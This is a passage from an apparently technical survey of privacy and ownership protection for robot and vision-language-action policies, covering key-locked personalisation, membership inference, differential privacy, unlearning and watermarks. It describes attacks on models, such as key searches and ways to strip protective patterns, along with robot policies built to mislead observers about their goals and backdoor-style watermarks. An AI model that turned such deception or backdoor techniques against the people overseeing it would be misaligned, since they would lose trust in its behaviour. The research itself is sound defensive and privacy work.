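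Suppose a layer receives two features with values 2 and 1, and its weights are 1 and 3. The rest of the network sends the tablets to a shelf if the weighted sum is above 2 and to the top drawer if it is below. Without a key, the sum is 2 + 3 = 5, so the tablets go on the shelf. Anna's key produces the multipliers 0.9 and −0.5, which make the sum 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, so the tablets go in the drawer. A wrong key might produce 0.9 and 0.8, which would make the sum 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2 and send the tablets to the shelf.

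The formula does not make wrong keys harmless, so the network has to learn to ignore them. It is trained to favour the user's preferred actions when given the right key and the general policy's actions otherwise. Christie and colleagues calculate that a single pass through all eight-character passwords would take more than 500 years, even at a nanosecond each, so they train on random keys, keys very close to the right one, and no key at all.

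The near misses matter because if each correct bit moved the robot's behaviour a little closer to Anna's, an attacker could flip one bit at a time and keep the changes that helped. Finding a 128-bit key would then take about 128 tries instead of up to 2¹²⁸.

Christie and colleagues compared PRoP with two networks of similar size: an ordinary network that takes the key as an extra input, and a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which learns a compact code for its inputs. The three tasks were moving to a target by imitation, reaching with a simulated arm by reinforcement learning, and recognising handwritten digits. In the digit task, the "personal" behaviour was to add a fixed number to every answer, so a 3 might become a 5.

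Over 100 simulated experiments, PRoP reportedly had a statistically significant advantage with right keys, random keys and keys wrong by one bit, though it was roughly level with the ordinary network on the simplest imitation task. The robot policies had only about 50,000 to 100,000 weights, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a VLA.

Twelve people then each chose a password and ordered a sandwich. A robot arm assembled sandwiches with each of the three methods, using the person's key, a random key and a key that was wrong by one bit. PRoP leaked the least on average, but the difference was significant only against the CVAE.

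The study's leakage score is also flawed because it counts poor performance as leakage. The score rises when a wrong key produces the user's sandwich, but also when the right key produces the wrong sandwich. A robot that ignored all keys and never made the user's sandwich would get one point for leakage, although nobody could learn the user's order from it.

### Whom the key keeps out

PRoP is best suited to protecting against a later user, such as a lodger who borrows Anna's robot and gets the general policy because they don't know her password.

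A thief who has the weights is harder to stop. Christie and colleagues say that their method mimics encryption because running a network on properly encrypted data was up to ten million times slower in their tests. Their method therefore lacks encryption's mathematical guarantees. The thief can try unlimited keys on a private computer and look for one that changes the robot's behaviour. The sandwich study used 32-bit keys, which have about 4.3 billion possible values. Trying them all would take about 72 minutes at a million a second, a realistic rate for the small simulated networks. A random 128-bit key would prevent this search, but a password that Anna can remember might not. The thief might also skip the key and search directly for multipliers that produce unusual behaviour, though nobody appears to have tested this attack.

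The key hides nothing from the developer, who needs both Anna's demonstrations and her key to train the network. When another user joins, the training objective again includes Anna's key and preferred behaviour, so the developer has a reason to keep them. Yet Christie and colleagues worry that manufacturers could share fine-tuning data with third parties.

The key also gives no protection while the robot is serving Anna. After she enters it, a visitor in the kitchen can see the robot open the top drawer and learn her preference, which the thief would have had to break the key to discover.

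### Recognising a surgeon or an operator

A policy may also learn traits that its developers did not intend it to reproduce. Zhan and Moore (2025), in *Agentic Surgical AI*, trained a model to predict surgeons' gestures, such as positioning the needle, from video of robotic suturing in JIGSAWS, a public set of recordings of eight surgeons. To personalise the predictions, they gave the model an embedding (a list of numbers) for each surgeon.

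Zhan and Moore made the embeddings in three ways. In the first, the model learned a separate embedding for each surgeon. In the second, a language model converted a phrase such as "Surgeon ID: 3" into numbers. The third was the same as the second, but the phrase also included the surgeon's average skill rating. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the real surgeons' embeddings from synthetic ones. In the table, precision is the share of embeddings the classifier labelled real that were real.

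| Embedding | Gestures predicted correctly | AUC of the attack | Precision of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned for each surgeon | 82.4% | 0.469 | 0 |
| From the ID | 83.3% | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| From the ID and skill rating | 83.9% | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Zhan and Moore conclude that richer embeddings improve prediction but make surgeons easier to identify. However, the classifier only had to distinguish real embeddings from synthetic ones, not match them to surgeons. Embeddings that a language model derived from a phrase may be easy to distinguish from synthetic ones even if they contain nothing about how the surgeon operates.

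The first row of the table supports this doubt. Zhan and Moore say that a separate embedding for each surgeon exposes identity directly, yet it scored as the safest in their test. The test may also have used only 18 embeddings, two of them real, which would fit all the scores they report for the first two rows.

Whatever the attack measures, it requires the embeddings, which are internal values, so someone who can only watch the operation or see the predicted gestures cannot run it.

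There is better evidence that movement itself can identify people. *Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for detecting when an impostor takes over the controls of a remotely operated robot. The method builds a statistical model of how each operator performs each gesture, then checks how well the models explain the latest second of movement. It was 81% accurate on JIGSAWS and 70% accurate when ten people moved a ring between pegs in virtual reality. In the ring task, it used the ring's velocity and orientation and the force applied, recorded 60 times a second, which is much more data than a bystander's phone would capture.

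A policy trained on one operator's demonstrations might reproduce enough of that person's style for the same method to recognise it. This is plausible for small datasets, since the cup-grasping policy described earlier closely followed its recorded motions. An attacker with black-box access could analyse the robot's commands, but nobody appears to have tried to identify an operator this way.

Differences in training can be visible in a robot's behaviour. In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026), the angle at which the robot let go distinguished two versions of π0.5 with an AUC of 0.958. However, one version succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and the other in two, so an observer could have told them apart by their success rates alone.

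### Working back from actions to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning can be used to copy a policy, and it can also reveal the goals behind a pattern of behaviour. It searches for a reward that would make the observed behaviour the best choice.

Suppose a robot loses one point for each step it takes. The nearest drawer is two steps away and the top drawer is five, but the robot always takes the tablets to the top drawer. If it is maximising its total points, the top drawer must be worth at least three points more than the nearest one. The difference could be four points or 400, since the robot would do the same in either case.

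Because many rewards fit the same behaviour, the observer needs a rule for choosing among them. Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, looked for small rewards that made the observed policy much better than the alternatives. They used this method to test whether private training stops an attacker who knows the environment and the trained policy from recovering the secret rewards.

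Prakash and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal and avoid holes on 24 grids of 5 by 5 or 10 by 10 squares. They used eight algorithms that add noise to protect the rewards with differential privacy, and tried nine privacy settings, including one with no noise. The error in the recovered rewards did not depend on the setting, and they concluded that these algorithms fail to protect the rewards.

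At the strictest privacy setting, six of the algorithms added noise with a standard deviation of 94,229 to a signal whose sensitivity was 1. An agent trained with that much noise would have learned almost nothing about the rewards. If the attack did just as well against this agent as against one trained without noise, it was probably recovering little from either.

The maps of recovered rewards are more convincing. For agents trained with one of the private algorithms, the attack found a barrier on one grid and the rewarding areas of another, although it also marked some apparent dead ends as rewarding.

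Protecting training data need not hide a goal. Rio, Barlier and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply differential privacy to whole recorded episodes, but as with a copied skill, this does not hide what all the episodes have in common. If all 50 of Anna's demonstrations end at the top drawer, the training can meet a strict privacy limit and still produce a robot that always goes there.

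### Misleading the observer

A robot could try to hide its goal by acting less predictably. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* examines a method that makes a policy as random as possible while keeping its average reward above a set minimum. Such a policy still chooses better actions more often. If the robot uses the top drawer 60% of the time, the middle one 30% and the bottom one 10%, someone who watches it for long enough can tell that Anna prefers the top drawer.

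The paper proves that this leak is general for a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. If the observer knows exactly how often the policy takes each action in each situation, the recovered reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. This holds for any minimum reward above what random behaviour would earn. In the experiments, the observer could work out a nearly optimal policy from ten demonstrations.

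The paper proposes misleading the observer instead. The robot visits places that the best policy would avoid, while still earning the minimum reward. On a frozen-lake grid, the correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.05 for one version and 0.34 for another. A form of private training that adds noise to the agent's estimates of future reward scored 0.11, so it hid the goal better than the second deceptive version. But Prakash and colleagues found that this kind of training performed much worse at the task than the other private algorithms, so it may hide the goal mainly because the agent fails to pursue it.

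Deception suits a forest ranger, who can waste a few patrols to keep poachers from learning where the animals are, but it suits Anna poorly because her robot would regularly have to put her tablets in the wrong drawer.

A robot can also hide its goal from an observer for a while. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes plans whose visible steps are consistent with several goals. To make such a plan, the robot needs a model of what the observer believes and can see, which might be only rough location data. In a kitchen, the robot could take a route that leads to both the cupboard and the drawers, but a visitor who is watching would know which one it was heading for once it opened the top drawer.

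### Preferences that a robot cannot both obey and hide

Suppose a visitor thinks Anna is equally likely to prefer the top or the bottom drawer. The robot puts her tablets in the drawer she prefers with probability *p*, say 95%, whichever drawer that is. A visitor who sees one placement and assumes it matches her preference will also be right with probability *p*. The robot can reduce the visitor to guessing only by choosing a drawer at random. No key, noise or training method can avoid this, because the visitor relies only on an action that Anna wants the robot to take.

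Having the robot ignore a user's preference some of the time is a poor compromise. If it follows Anna's preference 70% of the time, her tablets are in the wrong drawer 30% of the time, but a visitor who sees three independent placements and goes with the majority still identifies her preferred drawer 78% of the time.

The limit applies only to what the robot must do in front of the observer. *What does my knowing your plans tell me?* (Zhang, Shell and O'Kane, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving wheelchair in a home. A therapist needs to know that the patient goes outdoors every day, but the patient wants to keep private where a guest is sleeping. The wheelchair avoids occupied bedrooms, so its movements might reveal the guest's room. It can show the therapist the trip to the garden without showing which bedroom is occupied.

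Whether the wheelchair can keep information private depends on what an observer knows about its plan. If the observer knows that the wheelchair will check the master bedroom, its next move may show that the guest is in there. In a small simulated house, the privacy requirement was not met when the observer knew the exact plan, but could be met when the observer knew only how the house worked. Publishing a policy's weights could have a similar effect to revealing the plan, because anyone could run the policy in simulation and learn what each detour means.

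A surgical robot can suture well without reproducing one surgeon's personal style, so a developer can try to remove that style without making the robot less useful. Anna's robot, however, has to put her tablets in the right drawer, so to keep the drawer private she has to limit who sees the robot use it, for instance by having it put the tablets away after her visitors have left.

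## Limiting what a model can learn or retain from a demonstration

The owner of the demonstrations can limit what a policy learns or retains from them by altering them before release. The developer can do so by restricting each demonstration's influence during training or by editing the model afterwards. Controlling who can query or watch the robot does not change what its policy learned in training.

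| Measure | When it acts | What it should prevent | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable demonstrations | Before release | Outsiders training a useful policy on published data | The footage itself |
| Differentially private training | During training | An attacker telling whether the developer used a demonstration | Whatever many demonstrations have in common |
| Unlearning | After training | A model's continued dependence on a withdrawn demonstration | Copies of the old model |

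### Images that spoil training

A laboratory may want other researchers to test their policies on its demonstrations but not to train on them. Researchers can run this test without a robot by feeding the recorded images to a policy and measuring how far its actions are from the recorded ones. But the same images and actions are enough to train a policy by behaviour cloning.

*Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) introduces MUTE, a method that alters the images so that existing policies score about the same on them, while new policies trained on them fail. It leaves the instructions, robot states and actions unchanged. It changes each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see.

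MUTE alters each frame so that the image encodes the correct action. It condenses the next 50 actions into 24 numbers. In LIBERO, where each action consists of seven numbers, seven of the 24 give the current action and the other 17 summarise the later motion. Each number sets the strength of one faint pattern, 16 pixels square. MUTE adds the patterns together and repeats the result across half the image. When the gripper is about to close, certain patterns are stronger, whatever is on the table. A network trained on these images can learn to read the patterns instead of learning to recognise a mug and work out how to approach it. It then learns little that it can use in a real kitchen, where the patterns are missing.

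The paper's error measurements show this dependence. After 20,000 training steps on altered images from one LIBERO suite, a policy had an error of 0.013 on those images but 0.742 on the originals. A policy trained on the originals had an error of 0.024 on both.

Existing policies never learned the code, so the patterns need not affect them much. MUTE chooses patterns that strongly activate general-purpose image networks but barely change the actions of a reference policy. It then places them on the parts of each image that affect the reference policy least. Linking the noise to the actions matters more than making it stronger. In a test at twice the usual strength, random noise raised the reference policy's error by 66%. A policy trained on those noisy images still succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 74.2% for one trained on clean images. Noise linked to the actions changed the reference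 policy's error by 3.8%, but a policy trained on images with that noise never succeeded.

### Why the shortcut wins

The paper explains the effect with a least-squares model. Suppose a learner predicts an action *y*, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, from two clues. The scene provides *f*₁, which equals *y* plus an error with variance σ₁². The added patterns provide *f*₂, which equals *y* plus an independent error with variance σ₂². The learner predicts β₁*f*₁ + β₂*f*₂, and the weights that minimise its expected squared error are

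β₁ = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₁²σ₂²) and β₂ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₁²σ₂²).

The more reliable clue gets the larger weight. If the scene's error variance is 0.25 and the patterns' is 0.01, then β₁ is about 0.04 and β₂ about 0.95. On a clean image *f*₂ is missing, and the expected squared error becomes

(1 − β₁)² + β₁²σ₁² ≈ 0.93.

Predicting the average action every time would give an error of 1, so this learner is almost useless. Without the patterns, the learner would have given the scene a weight of 0.8 and had an error of 0.2.

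The paper's model is a linear formula with two inputs, which is much simpler than a VLA. The paper acknowledges that the model does not describe how a VLA trains or how much action error makes a robot fail, so experiments are needed to answer those questions.

### How well the protection holds

Most of the experiments used SmolVLA, a small open VLA. The table shows its success rate after training on each version of the data. Meta-World and RoboTwin are two other collections of simulated tasks.

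| Tasks | Clean images | Best of five other kinds of noise | MUTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 74.2% | 56.3% | 7.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 74.4% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 85.4% | 27.5% | 0.4% |
| Meta-World | 62.6% | 46.9% | 33.4% |
| RoboTwin | 78.4% | 57.3% | 17.0% |

Protection varied across tasks, which the averages do not show. On LIBERO-Spatial, the success rate fell to zero on eight of the ten tasks but was still 62% on another. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so the figures do not show how much the results vary between training runs.

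On a real two-armed robot, π0 handed over a cup in 90% of trials and washed a dish in 60% when trained on clean demonstrations. It never succeeded at either task when trained on the altered ones.

MUTE gave weaker protection against a model it had not been tuned for. OpenVLA, trained on the images designed around SmolVLA, still succeeded 26% of the time on LIBERO-Spatial, compared with 73% when trained on clean images. A data owner cannot know which model an outsider will train, so the 26% is a fairer guide to MUTE's protection than the 7% for SmolVLA.

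The researchers then tried simple ways to remove the patterns from the LIBERO-Spatial images before training SmolVLA.

| Treatment of the altered images | Success after training |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Random image changes during training | 10.2% |
| Slight blur | 12.2% |
| Conversion to greyscale | 23.4% |
| Reduction to eight levels per colour | 30.4% |

A version of MUTE with colourless patterns kept success at 0.0% after greyscale conversion, but the paper doesn't report a result for that version when colour levels are reduced. It also doesn't test compression or diffusion purification (cleaning up a picture with an image generator), although it cites both as ways to defeat similar protections.

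The release may contain what an attacker needs to remove the patterns. Because the actions are unaltered, someone who knows the method could calculate the 24 numbers for each of the roughly 53,000 frames in LIBERO-Spatial. Unlike ordinary scenery, each pattern repeats across the image and varies in strength with its number from frame to frame. An attacker could therefore probably use regression to estimate the patterns and subtract most of their effect. Nobody appears to have tried this.

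*Benchmarking Without Teaching* also assumes that the outsider has no other demonstrations. A robotics company usually has some, so it could test its new policy on them, notice the enormous error and look for a way to clean the images.

It is also unclear how well the altered data works as a benchmark for policies other than the reference. A release meets the paper's limits if the reference policy's error changes by at most 2% and the mean squared change in its predictions is at most 6% of its original error. When the researchers designed the patterns around a different SmolVLA policy, the figures for the usual reference rose to 3.8% and 6.4%, which exceed both limits. Such a benchmark could reverse the ranking of two policies with nearly equal scores.

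MUTE protects the owner's investment but not the people in the footage, because a viewer can still see the kitchen and the medicine labels. It can also harm developers who unknowingly train on the altered data and then deploy an unreliable robot. The paper recommends labelling altered releases, but an attacker would also learn from the label what to remove.

### Whose data counts as one record

The formal definition of differential privacy compares two neighbouring datasets, *D* and *D*′, which are identical except that one contains an extra record. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any such pair and any set *S* of possible trained models,

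Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The probabilities come from random choices during training. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding the record makes any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. A small positive δ allows for rare exceptions.

The definition does not specify what counts as a record. For robot data, it could be one time step, one demonstration or everything recorded from one person. *PrivORL* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the first two for policies that learn from recorded rewards. A doctor might contribute a single step, adjusting a patient's insulin and noting the response, while a driver might contribute a whole journey. The method in *Preserving Expert-Level Privacy in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) protects everything one expert contributed.

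A guarantee for small records gives much weaker protection to large ones. If two datasets differ by *k* records, the general guarantee weakens from ε to *k*ε, and δ grows too. If a developer protects single time steps with ε = 1, a demonstration of 125 steps counts as 125 records and has ε = 125, which is no protection. Even with ε = 0.1 per step, the demonstration would have ε = 12.5, and e^ε would be about 268,000. Attacks on VLAs work best on whole demonstrations, so a guarantee for single steps would not address the most serious threat.

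Protecting each demonstration separately may not be enough for a person who appears in many. If a therapist records 20 sessions and each has ε = 1, the general guarantee for the therapist has ε = 20. Grouping the recordings by therapist would fix this, but it might not protect a patient whom three therapists treated, because the patient's sessions would fall into three groups. The developer has to decide whom to protect and know who appears in each recording.

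Language models raise the same problem. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy for sequences of 1,024 tokens. The paper's own experiments protect whole documents, to reflect cases where each document belongs to a different person.

Some researchers define neighbours by similarity. In *Privacy-Preserving Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning with Privacy-Aware Learners* (2021), "teacher" agents share altered demonstrations with "students", and the guarantee makes an observation hard to distinguish from similar ones. The paper warns that an attacker can still recover an approximation of the training data and improve it by repeating queries. Even an approximation may be enough for an attacker who wants to see inside someone's bedroom. A developer's claim to use differential privacy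 therefore means little unless the developer also states how neighbours are defined and the value of ε.

### Clipping and noise

The standard method of private training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). To protect whole demonstrations, a developer repeats these steps:

1. Choose a random group of demonstrations.
2. For each one, calculate a gradient from all of its time steps. If the gradient is longer than a limit *C*, shrink it to length *C*.
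3. Add up the gradients, and add random noise to every number in the sum.
4. Divide by the expected size of the group, and update the weights.

With *C* = 1, a gradient of (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) stays the same. This clipping stops an unusual demonstration, such as the only one filmed in a bathroom, from dominating an update. The noise then hides whether the clipped gradient was in the sum.

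If the developer clipped each time step separately instead of clipping once per demonstration, a demonstration of 125 steps could contribute up to 125 times the limit.

Small datasets suffer most from the noise. For one update that uses every demonstration, with ε just below 1, a common formula sets the standard deviation of the noise at

*C* √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

With δ = 0.001, that is about 3.8*C*. Keeping the same overall guarantee over 1,000 such updates requires about 32 (√1000) times as much noise in each, or about 119*C*. Averaging over a fine-tuning set of 200 demonstrations reduces the noise to about 0.6*C* on each weight. That would still overwhelm the average gradient, whose length across all the weights is at most *C*. With 30,000 demonstrations and a stricter δ of 0.00001, the noise on each weight would be only about 0.005*C*.

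Training with fewer updates, or on a random sample of the data in each update, reduces the noise needed for a given privacy guarantee, but the number of demonstrations still matters most. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* notes that private fine-tuning generally needs large datasets and large batches. A factory with 200 demonstrations cannot make a batch of 2,000 different ones. Differential privacy is therefore hardest to apply to small fine-tuning sets, which are probably the robot data that leaks most.

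### What the guarantee allows an attacker

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes the usual privacy analysis as a game. A challenger runs a round of training on one of two neighbouring datasets and releases the update, and an adversary tries to tell which dataset the challenger used. The same idea applied to the finished model gives a limit on membership inference.

Let *D* contain a particular demonstration and *D*′ be the same dataset without it. An attacker looks at the trained model and answers "member" or "non-member". Let *S* be the set of models for which the answer is "member". If the developer trained on *D*, that answer is correct, so Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] is the true positive rate. If the developer trained on *D*′, it is wrong, so Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] is the false positive rate. Putting both into the definition gives

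true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

With ε = 1, a negligible δ and a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker can identify at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%, of members. At the same false positive rate, Peng and colleagues identified about 70% of single time steps on OpenVLA trained without differential privacy.

The same argument applied to the answer "non-member" gives a second limit, which is tighter when ε is large:

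true positive rate ≤ 1 − (1 − false positive rate − δ) / e^ε.

The table shows the lower of the two limits, with δ set to zero.

| ε | Most members an attacker can catch at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 5.1 | 99.4% | 16% |
| 8.2 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

These limits hold for any attacker, including one who has the weights and knows every other demonstration in the dataset. They are upper bounds, so a real attack may succeed much less often. But above an ε of about 5, the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing at a false positive rate of 1%, so a developer would have to test actual attacks to know whether the training had helped.

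### Private policies so far

Research on private control policies has used much simpler machines than a household robot. In 2024, Rio and colleagues trained policies from recorded steps and rewards with a privacy guarantee for each whole episode. They first trained a group of networks to predict how the environment responds to an action, clipping each episode's contribution and adding noise. They then trained the policy only in the simulator formed by these networks. Because this second step didn't use the recordings directly, the guarantee also covered the policy without further noise.

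An existing dataset for one of their tasks had only 40 episodes, which was too few, so they generated 30,000. The table compares the resulting policies with MOPO, a similar method without privacy protection.

| Task | ε | Score relative to MOPO |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 22.3 | 103% |
| | 5.1 | 98% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 85.0 | 84% |
| | 8.2 | 78% |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 94.2 | 96% |
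| | 17.0 | 87% |

The policies score well, but their privacy guarantees are weak. Even at the smallest ε, 5.1, the guarantee would allow an attacker to identify 99.4% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. Rio and colleagues concede that values this large do not give strong formal guarantees, but argue that the policies may still be safe in practice because real attackers know much less than the definition assumes. That is plausible, but they left tests with actual attacks to future work. The method also did worse on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with more joints, which is a bad sign for policies that take camera images.

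Stricter privacy guarantees reduce performance more, even on easy tasks. In *On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization* (2025), the better of two private algorithms scored about 479 out of 500 on a pole-balancing task at ε = 5, but about 401 at the stricter ε = 3.

Protecting each expert is even harder than protecting each episode. The expert-level method first looks for opening parts of recordings that the experts agree on, since these reveal little about any one expert. On small control tasks, it performed almost as well as training without privacy. But on two of these tasks, with ε of 5 or less, the privacy budget was too small for it to select enough of these openings, so it became ordinary DP-SGD.

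A data owner can also use differential privacy to produce artificial records and publish those instead of the real ones. *PrivORL* trains a generator on public data, continues training it on the sensitive data with DP-SGD, and releases only the generator's output. On maze tasks, policies trained on its artificial single-step records scored 51.9 on average with ε = 1 and 69.3 with ε = 10, while the best earlier method scored 11.7 and 18.9. Unlike MUTE, this approach lets outsiders train useful policies while protecting individual records. Removing the public pretraining lowered scores on one maze by about 26% at ε = 10.

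A VLA developer could follow that recipe by privately fine-tuning an open model on a hospital's demonstrations. Nobody appears to have published a VLA, or any other robot policy trained by imitation, fine-tuned this way. *RoboFL* (2026), a method for training world-action models across several institutions, offers no formal privacy guarantee either. How much private training would reduce a VLA's success rate is therefore unknown.

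### Withdrawing a demonstration after training

If a worker withdraws consent after a model is trained, the developer can delete the demonstration, but the weights still reflect it. Retraining from scratch without the demonstration removes its influence. Unlearning tries to get the same result with less computation by editing the trained model. A model trained with differential privacy and a small ε would hardly need either, since training without the demonstration would probably have produced a similar model.

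In *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues tested whether such edits work. They recorded 130 demonstrations of a robot arm carrying a cup. In 30, the arm released the cup in the wrong place and knocked over the target. They trained policies on all 130, then treated the 30 as recordings someone had asked them to remove.

They judged each edited policy against policies retrained on the other 100 demonstrations, using two measures:

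- *Behaviour* is the difference between the edited policy's actions and a retrained policy's actions in the same situations. Two retrained policies also differ slightly, because training is random, so the target is that normal difference and not zero.
- *Evidence* is how well a membership attack still recognises the 30 demonstrations. The target is the attack's result on retrained policies, which never saw them.

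The original ACT policy differed from a retrained policy by 3.99 at the moments when the faulty demonstrations began to go wrong, while retrained policies differed from each other by 1.81. An edit reduced the first difference to 3.45, closing about 25% of the gap (0.54 of 2.18). The membership attack had an average AUC of 0.64 on retrained ACT policies, instead of the expected 0.5. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small test of 30 members and 10 non-members.

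They compared three ways to edit a policy. "Redirect" trains it towards correct actions from the remaining demonstrations at the moments where the faulty ones diverge. Gradient ascent reverses normal training to increase the policy's error on the faulty demonstrations. Fine-tuning continues training on the 100 good demonstrations, and shows how much of any improvement comes from extra training. The table gives successes in 20 trials on the real robot and the AUC of the membership attack on π0.5.

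| Policy | ACT successes | π0.5 successes | AUC of the attack on π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on all 130 | 5 | 2 | 1.000 |
| Fine-tuned on the good 100 | 9 | 18 | 1.000 |
| Redirect | 18 | 17 | 1.000 |
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 8 | 1.000 |
| Retrained without the faulty 30 | 20 | 19 | 0.558 |

Redirect repaired both policies. For π0.5, plain fine-tuning worked about as well. One method succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and the other in 19, a difference that could be due to chance. The attack still separated the 30 faulty demonstrations perfectly from non-members on every edited version of π0.5, so an auditor could prove that they had been in the training data even though the robot had stopped knocking things over.

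Li and colleagues found the reason by measuring ACT's error in different parts of the recordings. They compared its error on the faulty demonstrations with that of a policy retrained without them. In the moments that redirect corrects, which make up only 8.6% of the frames, editing raised ACT's error from 26% to 107% of the retrained policy's. In the last 37% of the frames, it raised the error only from 17% to 20%, so the edited policy retained information about how each recording ended.

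Whether redirect is good enough depends on why someone wants the demonstrations removed. A factory correcting a robot's recurring mistake cares about the few moments when the robot goes wrong, but a patient who withdraws consent wants the whole recording removed, including the long stretches when nothing unusual happened.

### When worse predictions prove nothing

Training lowers a policy's error on its demonstrations, so making the policy forget one should raise its error on that demonstration, but only to the level of a policy retrained without it. The retrained policy would still predict many of the demonstrated actions fairly well, because it learned the same task from other demonstrations. An edit can raise the error past that level, so a higher error alone doesn't show that the policy has forgotten the demonstration.

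Gradient ascent had this effect on one ACT policy. The table shows what happens with longer editing. It reports error on the faulty demonstrations relative to that of retrained policies.

| Steps of gradient ascent | AUC of the attack | Relative error | Change in the behaviour gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.22 | none |
| 200 | 0.650 | 0.84 | 58% wider |
| 400 | 0.533 | 1.83 | 182% wider |

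After 200 steps, the policy's behaviour had moved further from that of a retrained policy, even though it seemed to have forgotten the demonstrations when judged by the AUC alone. After 400 steps, it predicted the faulty demonstrations far worse than a policy that had never seen them. An auditor could tell from an error that large that someone had edited the model.

The AUC doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an edit doubles the policy's error on every recording, the ranking of members and non-members stays the same, and so does the AUC.

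A higher error can also mean that the edit has damaged the whole policy. Li and colleagues compared 14 methods in a simulated task of picking up a can. EU-k brought the AUC within 0.008 of its target but left the policy unable to do the task. Only Redirect improved the success rate. Fine-tuning made little difference on average, and most of the other methods left the policy close to useless.

Gradient ascent was also unpredictable. When Li and colleagues repeated it on two other ACT policies trained in the same way, the relative error ended at 0.91 and 1.19, close to the target of 1. But the attack could still recognise the demonstrations, with AUCs of 0.91 and 0.86.

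Finally, they combined behaviour, relative error and AUC in one test. They retrained ACT 19 times without the faulty demonstrations and checked whether each edited policy could pass for a twentieth retrained one. Every edited policy was more unusual than all 19. A policy equivalent to a retrained one would be the most unusual of the 20 only one time in 20, so the test rejects equivalence for each edited policy at the 5% level. Passing the test would not prove that an edit had removed all traces of the faulty demonstrations, since a stronger attack might still find some.

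The test also requires 19 retrainings, whereas the edit it checks is meant to avoid just one. If a policy was fine-tuned on a few hundred demonstrations, the developer can retrain it from the same starting model without the demonstration in question, which takes about a day for OpenVLA. This removes the demonstration completely if the starting model was never trained on it. If the demonstration was in the pretraining data, retraining may be too expensive, and testing an edit would then be too expensive as well. The developer of an open model such as Praxis-1 also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

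## Proving that a policy was copied

Ownership verification means testing whether a suspect's policy came from the owner's. It can give the owner evidence for a lawsuit or for ending a contract, and may deter people who expect to be caught, but it doesn't block copying itself. Most methods test for something that an independently developed policy would be very unlikely to share with the owner's.

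A fingerprint is a distinctive response that the owner finds in a finished model, while a watermark is a signal that the owner adds. Researchers first tried both on small reinforcement learning policies. In *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) trained a CartPole policy to give a secret response to an unlikely sequence of events. *FLARE* (2023) fingerprinted policies without altering them, using specially computed changes to the input.

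Fingerprints seem to work poorly on VLAs, because different policies that succeed at a task tend to move alike. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how similar several models' responses to fingerprint queries were to those of an original model. A fine-tuned copy scored 0.9989, and a model without the owner's mark scored 0.9979. This gap is too small to support an accusation of copying.

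Three recent watermarks differ mainly in what the verifier needs. GuardVLA (Sun and colleagues) requires access to parts of the suspect's model. The method in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the commands that reach the robot's motors. CoNoCo, from *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025), can work from video of the robot.

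| Method | Where the owner puts the mark | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| GuardVLA | In the weights, through altered training images | Callable parts of the suspect's model |
| Seed watermark | In the random numbers that start each action chunk | Motor commands, with the images and instruction behind them |
| CoNoCo | In small random variations of each action | Film or motion tracking of the robot |

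### A mark in the weights

With GuardVLA, the owner marks a model while fine-tuning it. Software faintly alters every training image to hide a six-bit message, such as 010101, and the model learns the usual correct actions from these images. For π0.5, Sun and colleagues slightly warped the images instead. For comparison, they also trained a clean model on unaltered images and a "noise" model on images with other hidden messages.

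The marked model behaves normally, so the verifier needs special components to detect the mark. In a VLA, a part called the projector converts image features into a form that the language model can use. Sun and colleagues trained a substitute projector and a classifier to recognise the marked model and reject the other two. Part of this training minimises

max(0, *d*(clean, noise) − *d*(clean, marked) + 0.5),

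where *d* is the distance between two models' projected image features. If the clean and noise models are 0.2 apart, the marked model has to be at least 0.7 from the clean one to bring this to zero.

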